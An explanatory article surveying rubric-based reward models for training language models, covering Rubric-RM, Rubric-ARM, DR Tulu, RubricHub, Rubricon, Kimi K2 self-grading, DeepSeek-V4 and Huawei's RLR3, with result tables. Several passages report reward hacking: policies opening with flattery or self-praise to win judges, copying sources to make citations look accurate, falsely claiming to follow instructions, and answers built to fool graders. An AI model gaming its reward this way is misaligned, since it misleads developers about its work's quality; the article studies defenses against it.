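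Some of the guessed reasons will be wrong, so the team filtered them. A language model judged each pair again using the rubric, and the team discarded the rubric if the verdict contradicted the preference label. When a prompt had a longer ranked list of answers, the model judged every pair. The team kept the rubric if at least half the verdicts were right, and added only the correctly judged pairs to the dataset. The filter is fairly weak, because a rubric tested on a single pair would pass half the time even if the judge ignored it and guessed, and almost any rubric would pass on an easy pair.

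The team then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. One learned to write the rubric $\mathcal{R}$ from the prompt $x$ alone. The other learned to write the judgment $l$, an explanation followed by a verdict, from the prompt, the rubric and the two answers $y_c$ and $y_r$. For each training example, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rubric}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(\mathcal{R}_t \mid x, \mathcal{R}_{<t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{judge}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\phi(l_t \mid x, y_c, y_r, \mathcal{R}, l_{<t})$$

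where $t$ counts tokens. This is ordinary imitation. Each loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to every next token of the stored text. The two models together are called Rubric-RM.

The training examples for Rubric-RM's judge start with a "gatekeeper", the most important criterion that can be checked objectively. One test prompt asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The first answer is a single paragraph. The second has more detail but runs over the limit and contains a stray exam question. Two competing judges preferred the second answer for its detail. Rubric-RM's generator listed the paragraph limit as a hard rule, and its judge rejected the second answer for breaking it.

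The researchers averaged accuracy over ten sets of paired answers, most of them about following instructions:

| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to write a rubric and then judge | 57.7% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 61.7% |
| Rubric-RM | 70.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini writing rubrics, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judging | 71.3% |
| RM-R1, 14 billion parameters | 71.7% |
| Rubric-RM, majority of five votes | 73.0% |

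Rubric-RM's main result is its 8.4-point lead over the smaller RM-R1, but it uses two 8-billion-parameter models while RM-R1 uses one with 7 billion. The 12.4-point gain over the same Qwen model without fine-tuning is better evidence that the data helped. Rubric-RM also came within about a point of the commercial pair in the fourth row, which produced its training data.

In medicine, the judge improved much more than the policy trained on its labels. A version trained on the science data picked the better of two HealthBench answers 68.3% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the untrained Qwen model. The team used it to label preference pairs and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on them with DPO, which raised the policy's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8. Labels from the smaller RM-R1 raised it to 22.7.

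### Rubric-ARM: training the generator and the judge in turns

Rubric-RM's generator learned to reproduce stored rubrics, and its loss didn't depend on whether the rubrics it wrote helped the judge. Many of the same researchers changed this in February 2026 with Rubric-ARM, described in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They started from two models fine-tuned in the same way, then trained each with GRPO while the other stayed fixed.

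Write $o$ for the judge's verdict on a preference pair and $o^*$ for the label. The rewards are

$$R_{\text{judge}} = \mathbb{1}[o = o^*] + R_{\text{format}}, \qquad R_{\text{generator}} = \mathbb{1}[o = o^*]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The format reward requires the judge to address every criterion, give an overall justification and then state its decision. In the judge's turn, the generator writes one rubric per prompt, and the judge trains on these stored rubrics. In the generator's turn, the generator tries out different rubrics. The judge applies each one once, and a rubric earns 1 if the verdict is correct. The generator never sees the two answers, so it can't earn this reward by telling the judge which one won.

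Xu and colleagues always start with the judge. Their argument concerns the noise in each model's gradient, the estimated direction in which training should change its parameters. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the judge is right when it uses rubric $r$. Let $u_j$ and $u_r$ be the directions that would make a given verdict or rubric more probable. With a stored rubric $\bar r$, the variance of the judge's gradient is

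$$p(\bar r)\,\big(1-p(\bar r)\big)\,\lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

and the variance of the generator's gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(r)\,(1-p(r))\,\lVert u_r\rVert^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u_r\big)$$

The first term comes from the judge's unreliability. If the judge is right 60% of the time whatever the rubric contains, a good rubric often gets 0 and a useless one often gets 1. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50% and shrinks as the judge improves, so training the judge first gives the generator a cleaner signal. The second term comes from the generator trying different rubrics, which push its parameters in different directions. The judge has no such term because its rubric is fixed.

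The proof that the generator's gradient is noisier assumes that $u_r$ isn't much smaller than $u_j$. Xu and colleagues consider this plausible because both models write texts of similar length, but they don't measure it. The proof also compares only the noise in the two models' gradients, so it doesn't directly show that one order of training produces better models.

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the ten tests used for Rubric-RM. Training the generator first lowered the average to 72.4%, and removing the format reward lowered it to 72.6%. Most of both drops comes from one test of precise instruction following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4% with the order reversed and to 25.6% without the format reward. On the other nine tests, the average differences are only about 0.8 and 0.6 points. The order and the format reward clearly matter for checking exact instructions, but there is little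 evidence that they matter elsewhere.

The full method beat Rubric-RM by 4.7 points and reached 76.2% with five votes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model without this training, scored 78.5%. Xu and colleagues also used both systems to label preference pairs for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The table compares the resulting policies with those that Viswanathan and colleagues trained using checklists and the Skywork reward model.

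| Source of the preference labels | IFEval, average | InfoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 52.9 | 47.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 57.8 | 47.1 |

Of the two older sources, checklists had worked better for following instructions and Skywork for general conversation. Rubric-ARM did well on both kinds of test. This may be because its principles cover qualities, such as tone and coherence, that a list of the user's requirements leaves out.

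To train a policy with GRPO, Xu and colleagues had to turn Rubric-ARM's comparisons into scores. They had the policy write one reference answer with no randomness, then several sampled answers. The judge compared each sampled answer with the reference twice, in both orders, and the reward was the share of comparisons the answer won. Because that share can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, many answers will tie. Averaged over IFEval, IFBench (another test of instruction following) and AlpacaEval, the policy improved from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1 was the judge.

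### Why mistakes about the best answers do the most damage

Accuracy on preference pairs counts all mistakes equally. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argued that in reinforcement learning, the reward's accuracy matters most among the answers it scores highest, because the policy produces more and more of those answers as training proceeds.

Their argument starts from a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible policy under such a penalty takes the starting model's probability for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and multiplies it by an exponential of the reward:

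$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose that every answer has a true quality between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting model's answers that it beats. An imperfect reward puts these answers in a different order. Let $u$ be an answer's rank under the imperfect reward, also from 0 to 1, and let $s(u)$ be the true quality of the answer at that rank. The trained policy's average true quality is then a weighted average of $s$:

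$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, s(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially with the rank. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of the ranking supplies 63% of the trained policy's answers and the bottom half supplies less than 1%. The formula gives the following chances that the trained policy's answer is truly better than one from the starting model:

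| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 90.0% |
| Reverses the order of the worst half | 89.8% |
| Reverses the order of the best half | 59.5% |

The policy moves equally far from the starting model in all three cases, so a developer watching only that distance and the average reward would see no difference between them.

The derivation assumes that equally good answers get equal rewards. Real judges break this, for instance when they give extra credit to an answer that praises itself. The formula also weights answers by their reward rank rather than their quality. A bad answer with a top score is therefore at least as harmful as confusion between two excellent ones, but Zhang and colleagues concentrated on the excellent answers.

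A weak starting model rarely produces excellent answers, so the researchers took them from stronger models. A scalar reward model trained on such answers can learn to recognize the stronger models' style. In their test, adding 5,000 of these answers to 5,000 of the policy's own didn't help a scalar model guide the policy. A rubric restricts the judge to the listed criteria, so style has less influence.

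To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 reads two strong answers along with the current criteria, then adds or revises criteria to capture what separates the answers. The judge scores all the available answers with the new rubric, and the two highest scorers become the next pair. In one medical case, two strong answers had tied until the refined rubric required a call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them included.

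The researchers tested this by using GRPO with different rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with no assistant training. They called answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite "good" and answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro "great". The "diverse" rubrics used 16 answers per prompt from a wider set of top models. GPT-4.1 compared each trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's finished version of the same model. The first three columns show the policy's win rate.

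| Training | General | Health | Finance | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating great answers, no rubric | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% | 30.0% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 30.0% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 29.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 31.6% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 33.5% |
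| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 35.1% |

Refining rubrics with pairs of great answers produced better results than using pairs of good answers in every column, and adding more pairs helped further. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues did this so that differences in how two models judge answers wouldn't obscure the effect of refinement, but it favors the rubrics. The HealthBench scores are more independent and show the same pattern with smaller gains. In health and general conversation, training on the great answers directly worked better than training with unrefined rubrics, so a developer who already has strong answers should try imitating them first.

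The rubrics' measured accuracy only partly supports the theory. The team measured how often each rubric picked the same answer as GPT-4.1, counting ties as wrong. On pairs of better answers, accuracy was 40.3% with the unrefined rubric, 49.2% with four great pairs, and 47.9% with diverse ones. On pairs of worse answers, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. Accuracy improved most among strong answers, as the theory recommends, but this can't fully explain the training results, because the diverse rubrics trained the best policies despite their slightly lower accuracy on those answers.

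The team also trained for longer than usual. With an unrefined rubric, or one refined with a single pair, the policy's win rate and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly. With the diverse rubrics, the win rate and scores also fell, but much later.

### DR Tulu and rubrics that change during training

A rubric written before training can't cover everything the policy will do. *DR Tulu*, a paper from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, addressed this by adding criteria throughout training. Its 8-billion-parameter policy learned to search the web and scientific papers, then write a long report with citations. This task is hard to grade from memory because the facts may be recent or obscure, and a question such as "Write a survey paper about RAG" (a technique for giving language models retrieved documents) has many acceptable answers.

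Before training, a program searches the web for each question and gives the results to GPT-4.1, which writes a first set of criteria that stays in use throughout. Then, at every step of training:

1. The policy searches and writes several reports on the same question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the search results behind them and the current criteria, and proposes up to five new ones. Positive criteria describe a strength or a newly found fact that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Negative criteria describe a fault in the reports.
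3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 Mini, scores the reports on all the criteria, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. A program deletes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only a fixed number from the top.

Under GRPO, a criterion that every report meets has no effect on training, so the judge doesn't need to score it. For a criterion that a report either meets or doesn't, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the share of reports that meet it. The standard deviation is 0.5 if four of eight reports meet the criterion, and 0.33 if only one does. Ranking criteria by standard deviation therefore favors those that split the group evenly, but it ignores importance. A criterion that catches a dangerous error in one of eight reports would rank below a layout criterion that half of them meet.

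Search made the criteria more concrete. A language model classified 56% of the criteria written with search results as specifying exactly what an answer should contain, compared with 22% of those written from memory. In a short, 500-step training experiment with fixed rubrics, the average score over four benchmarks was 54.7 before training. It was 54.8 after training with one general rubric, 55.6 with criteria written from memory and 56.7 with search-based criteria. Nearly all of the gain with search-based criteria came from a benchmark on summarizing scientific literature, where the score rose from 73.4 to 82.8. Scores on the other three stayed about level or fell slightly.

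Adding criteria during training improved the average by up to two more points over search-based rubrics alone, and the gap widened as training went on. In a small demonstration, the researchers trained on the RAG question alone, and some of the surveys unexpectedly contained Python code, a known tendency of Qwen models. GPT-4.1 added negative criteria about irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer. Added criteria can also penalize a policy that copies source text word for word to make its citations look accurate.

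The final model averaged 65.6 on the four benchmarks, compared with 53.9 before reinforcement learning and 64.9 for OpenAI's commercial Deep Research. The strength of the GPT judges explains little of the gain. In a shorter run, the average rose by 4.4 points when Qwen3-8B, the model from which the policy had started, wrote and applied the criteria, compared with 5.7 points using the GPT models. The full method is expensive, because the final run took 27,000 GPU hours and every step also required calls to the rubric generator and the judge.

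Changing the rubric also makes the reward harder to interpret. An average reward of 0.6 late in training may reflect stricter criteria than 0.6 at the start. The runs with the highest training rewards didn't always do best on the benchmarks, which the researchers attribute partly to the benchmarks' use of different judges and criteria.

### RubricHub: 110,000 rubrics

Writing criteria in advance is simpler, and by 2026 models could write them in bulk. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) released about 110,000 prompts with rubrics covering medicine, science, writing, instruction following and conversation. The medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria each, compared with 7.5 in those of Gunjal and colleagues.

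The team, led by researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, built the rubrics in three stages. First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote criteria after reading a sample answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. Next, a model merged the lists, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. Finally, a model compared two of the highest-scoring answers and added harder criteria based on what made them exceptional, much as in *Chasing the Tail*. For example, if a rubric already required code to be correct, the model might add a criterion requiring it to handle a rare case efficiently.

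The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on medical rubrics from each stage:

| Medical rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| One request to GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With sample answers and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With several models' criteria merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every stage improved results on both medical benchmarks, but training on the simplest rubrics produced 38.1 of the 43.4 points gained on HealthBench. Asking a strong model once for a rubric now provides most of the benefit, at least for a policy with no earlier assistant training.

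Li and colleagues produced new rubrics for the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues had used. Training on the new rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 62.1, compared with 47.7 for the originals. The 14.4-point gain reflects both better methods and better models, since GPT-4o wrote the original rubrics and much newer models wrote the replacements.

The team's best medical policy, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5 at 67.2. The team first trained it to imitate selected GPT-5.1 answers, then used reinforcement learning with medical rubrics only, since each field had its own reinforcement learning run. GPT-5 was still far ahead on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test, where it scored 85.7 and the team's science policy scored 58.5, so the HealthBench result does not show that a model of this size had caught up with GPT-5 in general. HealthBench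 rewards thorough answers that cover many specific points, and training on 30-item medical rubrics teaches a model to write such answers.

Including criteria that penalize mistakes lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, so the released method uses only positive criteria. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge, which was less accurate on negative criteria. Leaving out negative criteria is practical, but it is a drawback in medicine, where some of the most important criteria concern dangerous advice.

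### Rubricon and the comparison with experts

The evidence for RubricHub comes mainly from models trained with its rubrics. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) also compared generated rubrics directly with rubrics written by experts. Its method, developed at the company Handshake AI, prompts an existing model for five draft rubrics, then improves one by testing it on sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. It needs no preference labels and doesn't involve training a rubric generator.

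For each criterion, a program subtracts the share of weak-model answers that meet it from the share of strong-model answers that do. Rubricon keeps the draft with the largest average difference, then looks for gaps in four ways. It borrows criteria from the unused drafts, checks the rubric against each requirement in the prompt, and writes deliberately bad answers to find faults that the rubric misses. It also writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion, and another model call searches that answer for omissions. Finally, Rubricon deletes criteria that weak answers meet noticeably more often than strong ones, along with any that an evasive answer could satisfy.

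One user asks about over-the-counter medicine for a friend who has eaten peanuts, has severe throat swelling and is turning pale. An early version of the rubric required the answer not to reassure the user that the friend could safely stay at home. Rubricon deleted this criterion because an answer could meet it without giving any help. It kept the criterion that the answer tell the user to call emergency services.

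Tkachenko and colleagues compared generated rubrics with experts' rubrics by having eight recent models answer each prompt, ranking the answers by each rubric, and measuring the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Rubricon averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks. The next best method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones, averaged 0.393. Pooling all five drafts gave 0.402 but used about 103 criteria per prompt, compared with about 32 for Rubricon.

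The OpenRubrics generator did much worse than Rubricon on HealthBench, with a correlation of 0.119 compared with 0.388. The comparison was uneven because OpenRubrics used an 8-billion-parameter model that saw only the prompt, while Rubricon used GPT-5.1 with sample answers and, for HealthBench, an expert-written answer. The ban on specific facts in OpenRubrics principles probably also lowered its correlation, since physicians' criteria contain many such facts. The gap was small, at 57.5% and 59.8%, when the task was to predict which of two answers people preferred.

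Even 0.388 is a modest correlation, though the test is hard because strong models differ little in quality. On a typical medical prompt, Rubricon and the physicians would put the eight answers in noticeably different orders.

Rubrics that disagree with experts on single prompts can still train a good policy if their errors partly cancel out over many prompts. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with those from Recursive Rubric Decomposition. They then graded answers to 500 other prompts using the physicians' rubrics and three different judges:

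| Judge for the final test | Trained on Recursive Rubric Decomposition | Trained on Rubricon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, also the training judge | 70.8% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.8% | 67.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6% | 57.1% |

The starting model scored about 61% with the first judge. Training on either set of rubrics clearly improved that score, and Rubricon's advantage was about three points. The advantage held with judges not used in training, so it is unlikely that the policy had merely learned to produce answers that Gemini scores highly. The scores depended far more on the judge than on the training rubrics. Using the same physician-written criteria, one judge gave the Rubricon-trained answers 73.9% and another gave them 57.1%.

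Tkachenko and colleagues report no score for a policy trained on the physicians' own rubrics, so their experiment doesn't measure how much quality a developer loses by using generated rubrics instead. They recommend that experts review and improve every generated rubric, which they expect to take far less time than writing one from scratch.

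## July 2025 to 2026: laboratories train the model to grade

Most of the policies that researchers trained on generated rubrics had between 7 and 30 billion parameters. Moonshot AI had already used rubrics on a much larger model, Kimi K2, in July 2025. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, and it judged its own answers on open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

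### Kimi K2 as its own judge

Moonshot first trained Kimi K2 to judge answers during supervised fine-tuning, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, compared them in pairs using written rubrics, and ranked them (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025).

Moonshot's three core rubrics describe how its assistant should behave in general. It should answer clearly without unnecessary detail, converse naturally, and keep an objective tone, without flattery or remarks about the user's question. Moonshot's data team wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. To stop reward hacking, the company also added "prescriptive rubrics" that prohibit opening with a compliment such as "Good question!" and including sentences that explain why the answer is good. A month later, the Rubicon team reported finding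 the same two tricks in its own training runs.

Rubicon gave such answers a reward of zero, but K2 had more freedom in grading them. Moonshot could mark some rubrics as mandatory, yet K2 still weighed the rubrics against its own judgment of what makes a good answer. Because this aggregation is implicit, nobody can tell from the rubrics how much an opening compliment counts against an answer.

Once each answer to a prompt has a reward $r_i$, training minimizes the average over the group of

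$$\big(r_i-\bar r-\tau\log\rho_i\big)^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\tau$ is a positive constant, and $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The loss is zero when each answer's probability has changed by a factor of $e^{(r_i-\bar r)/\tau}$. If $\tau$ were 0.1, an answer scoring 0.2 above the average should become about 7.4 times as probable. Like GRPO, K2's formula uses only each reward's distance from the group's average, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the gaps between scores matters. Moonshot doesn't explain how it turned K2's pairwise comparisons into these rewards.

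A judge trained only on its own judgments could drift away from any sensible standard. To prevent this, Moonshot kept training the judge on problems with verifiable rewards, using the policy's latest answers to them. The company argues that better judgment on these problems carries over to tasks with no correct answer.

Earlier experiments give this argument mixed support. Mathematics data made DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek's 2025 judge, better at comparing chat answers. But the judge that Mahan and colleagues trained only on mathematics, code and logic became slightly less accurate on other subjects. Checkable problems may therefore help mainly when mixed with other training data. K2's judge was also trained on preference data, so it is closer to DeepSeek-GRM.

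Moonshot published no comparison between K2 and a version trained without self-grading. On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. That ranking also depends on the model's size and its other training, so it doesn't show how much self-grading helped.

The company acknowledges that, as a side effect of its rubrics, K2 may sound certain when the evidence is mixed. The rubrics favor a single decisive answer when the user asks for a recommendation, and they penalize hedges such as "I might be wrong". A more accurate judge would not fix this, because it would still apply the same criteria.

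Moonshot also used rubrics to prepare K2's other training data. To teach the model to use software tools, Moonshot simulated thousands of agents and wrote a rubric for each task, covering what counts as success and which tools the agent should use. A judge discarded the failed attempts, and K2 was trained to imitate the rest. For instruction following, Moonshot added a check for cases where the model falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

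The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (February 2026) describes how Moonshot extended generative reward models beyond conversation to agents that write code, search for information or produce finished artifacts. On these tasks, the judge's scores supplement a verified reward. For example, a program can check whether the code works, while the judge scores whether the result looks good and has the right level of detail. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different contexts to keep the policy from adapting too closely to any one of them, but the report gives no figures for how well this worked.

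### DeepSeek-V4 drops the scalar reward model

DeepSeek's earlier models had relied on learned reward models for tasks without a checkable answer. The company trained a reward model for V3 from V3 itself, using preference data that included the reasoning behind each score. It hoped the reasoning would reduce reward hacking (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). R1's reward model for helpfulness output a single number, and training against it for too long made the policy worse at programming.

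DeepSeek abandoned scalar reward models with V4, in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and a generative reward model for those that aren't. For the latter, DeepSeek prepared what it calls rubric-guided data. It also applied reinforcement learning to the generative reward model, which is the same network as the policy, so the model learned to answer and grade together.

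DeepSeek claims that the scores are "highly robust" because the model can use its reasoning ability when it grades. It also says the model performs better with less labeling because it generalizes from a small, diverse set of human annotations.

The claims are hard to assess because DeepSeek gives the subject only one paragraph in a report that is 58 pages long, according to TechNode's *deepseek v4 report shows multiple rd staff departures* (2026). The paragraph doesn't include a sample rubric, the formula for the judge's reward, the number of annotations or any measure of the judge's accuracy. It also has no comparison with a scalar reward model or a separate judge, so it isn't clear what the performance is better than. DeepSeek-GRM's reward for ranking the preferred answer first would fit the description, but DeepSeek doesn't say whether it used that reward again.

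The released model also learned from these scores indirectly. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, each in a field such as mathematics, coding or instruction following, using GRPO and the reward models. It then merged them by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and training moves its probability for each token closer to the relevant specialist's. If a specialist had learned to fool the judge, the final model could learn the same trick by imitation, without a judge scoring its answers.

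### Arguments for and against self-grading

Answering and grading require much of the same knowledge, which is why Zhang and colleagues' verifiers improved when they also learned to solve problems. A separate judge doesn't benefit from what the policy learns unless the developer retrains it.

A shared network also keeps the judge from falling behind the policy. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia reports that larger, more capable policies exploited flaws in the reward model more often, especially when the reward model was smaller or weaker. Nvidia addressed this by training a separate judge from an early version of the same large model, so a judge can be as strong as the policy without sharing its network. With a shared network, though, the judge is updated continuously and the developer doesn't have to run a second large model.

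The main drawback of having a model grade itself is that the policy and the judge have the same blind spots. A model that wrongly treats a dose as safe will recommend it, then approve the recommendation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which language models could not reliably correct themselves without outside feedback, and other work in which critiques that used tools such as calculators beat self-criticism without tools. These findings may apply less to self-grading today, because the models tested are now old and ranking several answers is easier than correcting one. The judge only has to pick out the better answer. Still, a rubric with outside information is especially useful for self-grading, because it can expose a mistake that the policy and the judge share.

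Zheng and colleagues found that some judges favored their own answers over those of other models, a bias known as self-preference. In reinforcement learning, however, all the answers in a group come from the same policy, so an equal bonus for every answer cancels out when the trainer subtracts the group's average. Self-preference can still do harm if the judge prefers the answers most typical of the model, because training then strengthens habits the model already has. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, describes a related effect in *GLM-5* (2026). Models that learn only from model-written answers tend to become wordy and formulaic, so the company added answers by human experts as examples of style.

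Developers who let a policy grade itself also lose a fixed standard for measuring progress. One could test self-grading by training three copies of a policy, one graded by itself, one by a frozen copy, and one by a separate judge of similar strength, and then having an outside judge grade all three. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek has published such a test with the models discussed here.

### RLR3: a program or a judge for each criterion

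In May 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Huawei published a much fuller recipe, called RLR3, in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026). They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer questions about images, and used a separate language model to grade its answers.

A program can often check only part of an answer to a question about an image. It can compare the final number with the known answer, but it can't verify that an explanation describes the picture correctly. Ordinary verifiable rewards depend only on the final answer. RLR3 classifies each criterion separately by whether a program can check it.

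Several leading models each draft a rubric for a question, and a model then merges the drafts, keeping the criteria that most drafts share. Each criterion is either essential or additional and has a weight from 1 to 3. When the question has a trustworthy reference answer, the model that drafts the rubric must confirm that this answer meets every essential criterion.

Suppose that a question asks when a train leaves and the correct time is 18:15. Grading then takes two steps:

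1. A language model, acting as an extractor, reads the policy's answer and copies out the time it gives.
2. A program compares that time with 18:15, which the extractor never sees.

If the extractor were given the target, it might output 18:15 even when the answer contained another time or none. The library of programs covers text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and points and boxes in an image. For example, the program for expressions accepts 2/3 when the target is 4/6.

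For criteria that need interpretation, the same language model acts as a judge. It reads the answer and a written reference, then awards 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, because a model with the image might work out the solution itself and credit the policy with something missing from its answer.

Yu and colleagues also prevent rubric writers from presenting an opinion as a checkable fact, by allowing programs to check only values that come directly from the answer. Without this rule, an extractor could judge whether an answer correctly places a man in a red hat to the left of a bicycle and output "true". A program could then confirm that "true" matches "true", and the result would look verified but depend entirely on the language model.

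### How RLR3 combines the scores

Some of the programs give partial credit, and good answers can then bunch together near the top. Three answers that copy a passage from a document might score 0.99, 0.96 and 0.92. RLR3 spreads such scores out within each group. If $s$ is an answer's score on a criterion, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the group, the new score is

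$$\tilde s = \ell + \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}\,(u-\ell)$$

The lower limit $\ell$ is 0.5 if every score reaches a chosen threshold, and 0 otherwise. The upper limit $u$ is 1 if at least one score exceeds the threshold, and 0.5 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, the three answers now score 1, 0.79 and 0.5. If every answer in a group is bad, the limits prevent rescaling from giving the best one full marks. If all the answers score the same, a separate rule gives them one of the two limits.

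The final reward is the weighted sum of these scores, multiplied by two switches that are each 0 or 1:

$$\tilde r = m_{\text{content}}\; m_{\text{format}} \sum_k w_k\, \tilde s_k$$

The format switch is 0 if the answer repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages. The content switch is 0 if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on two or more of them. In the bicarbonate example from *Rubrics as Rewards*, an answer that recommended the full 780 units all at once received 32% of the marks. Under RLR3 it would score 0, because recommending about 150 units was an Essential criterion.

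Together, the two rules can penalize small differences heavily. After the spreading step, only the best of the three copied passages has a full score, and the other two count as partial successes. If the rubric has another essential criterion with closely bunched scores, an answer slightly behind the best on both criteria gets zero, however accurate it is. Criteria scored only as right or wrong don't cause this problem.

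### Training RLR3's judge

Yu and colleagues found that a language model of moderate size made many mistakes when extracting values and grading criteria. They trained it on 18,251 examples containing 58,224 criteria, about 61% of them checkable by a program. Several leading models had graded every example, and the researchers used the models' median score for each criterion as the label. For a checkable criterion, the label also included a value extracted by one of the models whose score matched the median.

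The training used two rewards. The format reward was 1 if the output was valid structured data with every required field, and 0 otherwise. The content reward was the fraction of criteria for which the extracted value or the judge's score was right. Training didn't reward the written reasoning directly, because a program can't check it.

The researchers then tested the judge on 1,000 new examples with 3,148 criteria. All figures are percentages.

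| Judge | Right program or path chosen | Extracted values correct | Judged scores correct | Criteria fully correct | Examples with every criterion correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.0 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuned to imitate the labels | 100.0 | 96.1 | 91.4 | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100.0 | 96.3 | 93.1 | 95.0 | 87.3 |

Imitation accounts for nearly all the improvement, and reinforcement learning adds only 0.7 points per criterion. The 95.0% measures agreement with labels from leading models rather than people, so if those models share a mistake, the judge scores well by repeating it. Because a rubric here has about three criteria, the judge still gets at least one wrong on one example in eight.

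Yu and colleagues also tested how well the judge resists manipulation, which accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show. They used language models to write 1,000 bad answers of four types: answers that discuss the problem but never give a solution, fluent answers about something else, plausible answers with a mistake, and answers designed to fool the judge. An answer of the last type might replace the solution with impressive jargon, or present a long formula and assert that it simplifies to the right value. The table shows how often the judge gave these answers credit for criteria they didn't meet, along with its accuracy on ordinary answers. The last three rows each show results with one protection removed. All figures are percentages.

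| Judge | Accuracy, ordinary answers | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Designed to fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Judge can see the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Judge can see the hidden targets | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No checking by program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The four versions are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers. The version without programs does slightly better, so a developer who measured only this accuracy might remove a useful protection. Each protection reduces undeserved credit by a few points at most, but in reinforcement learning a policy can learn to exploit a weakness repeatedly.

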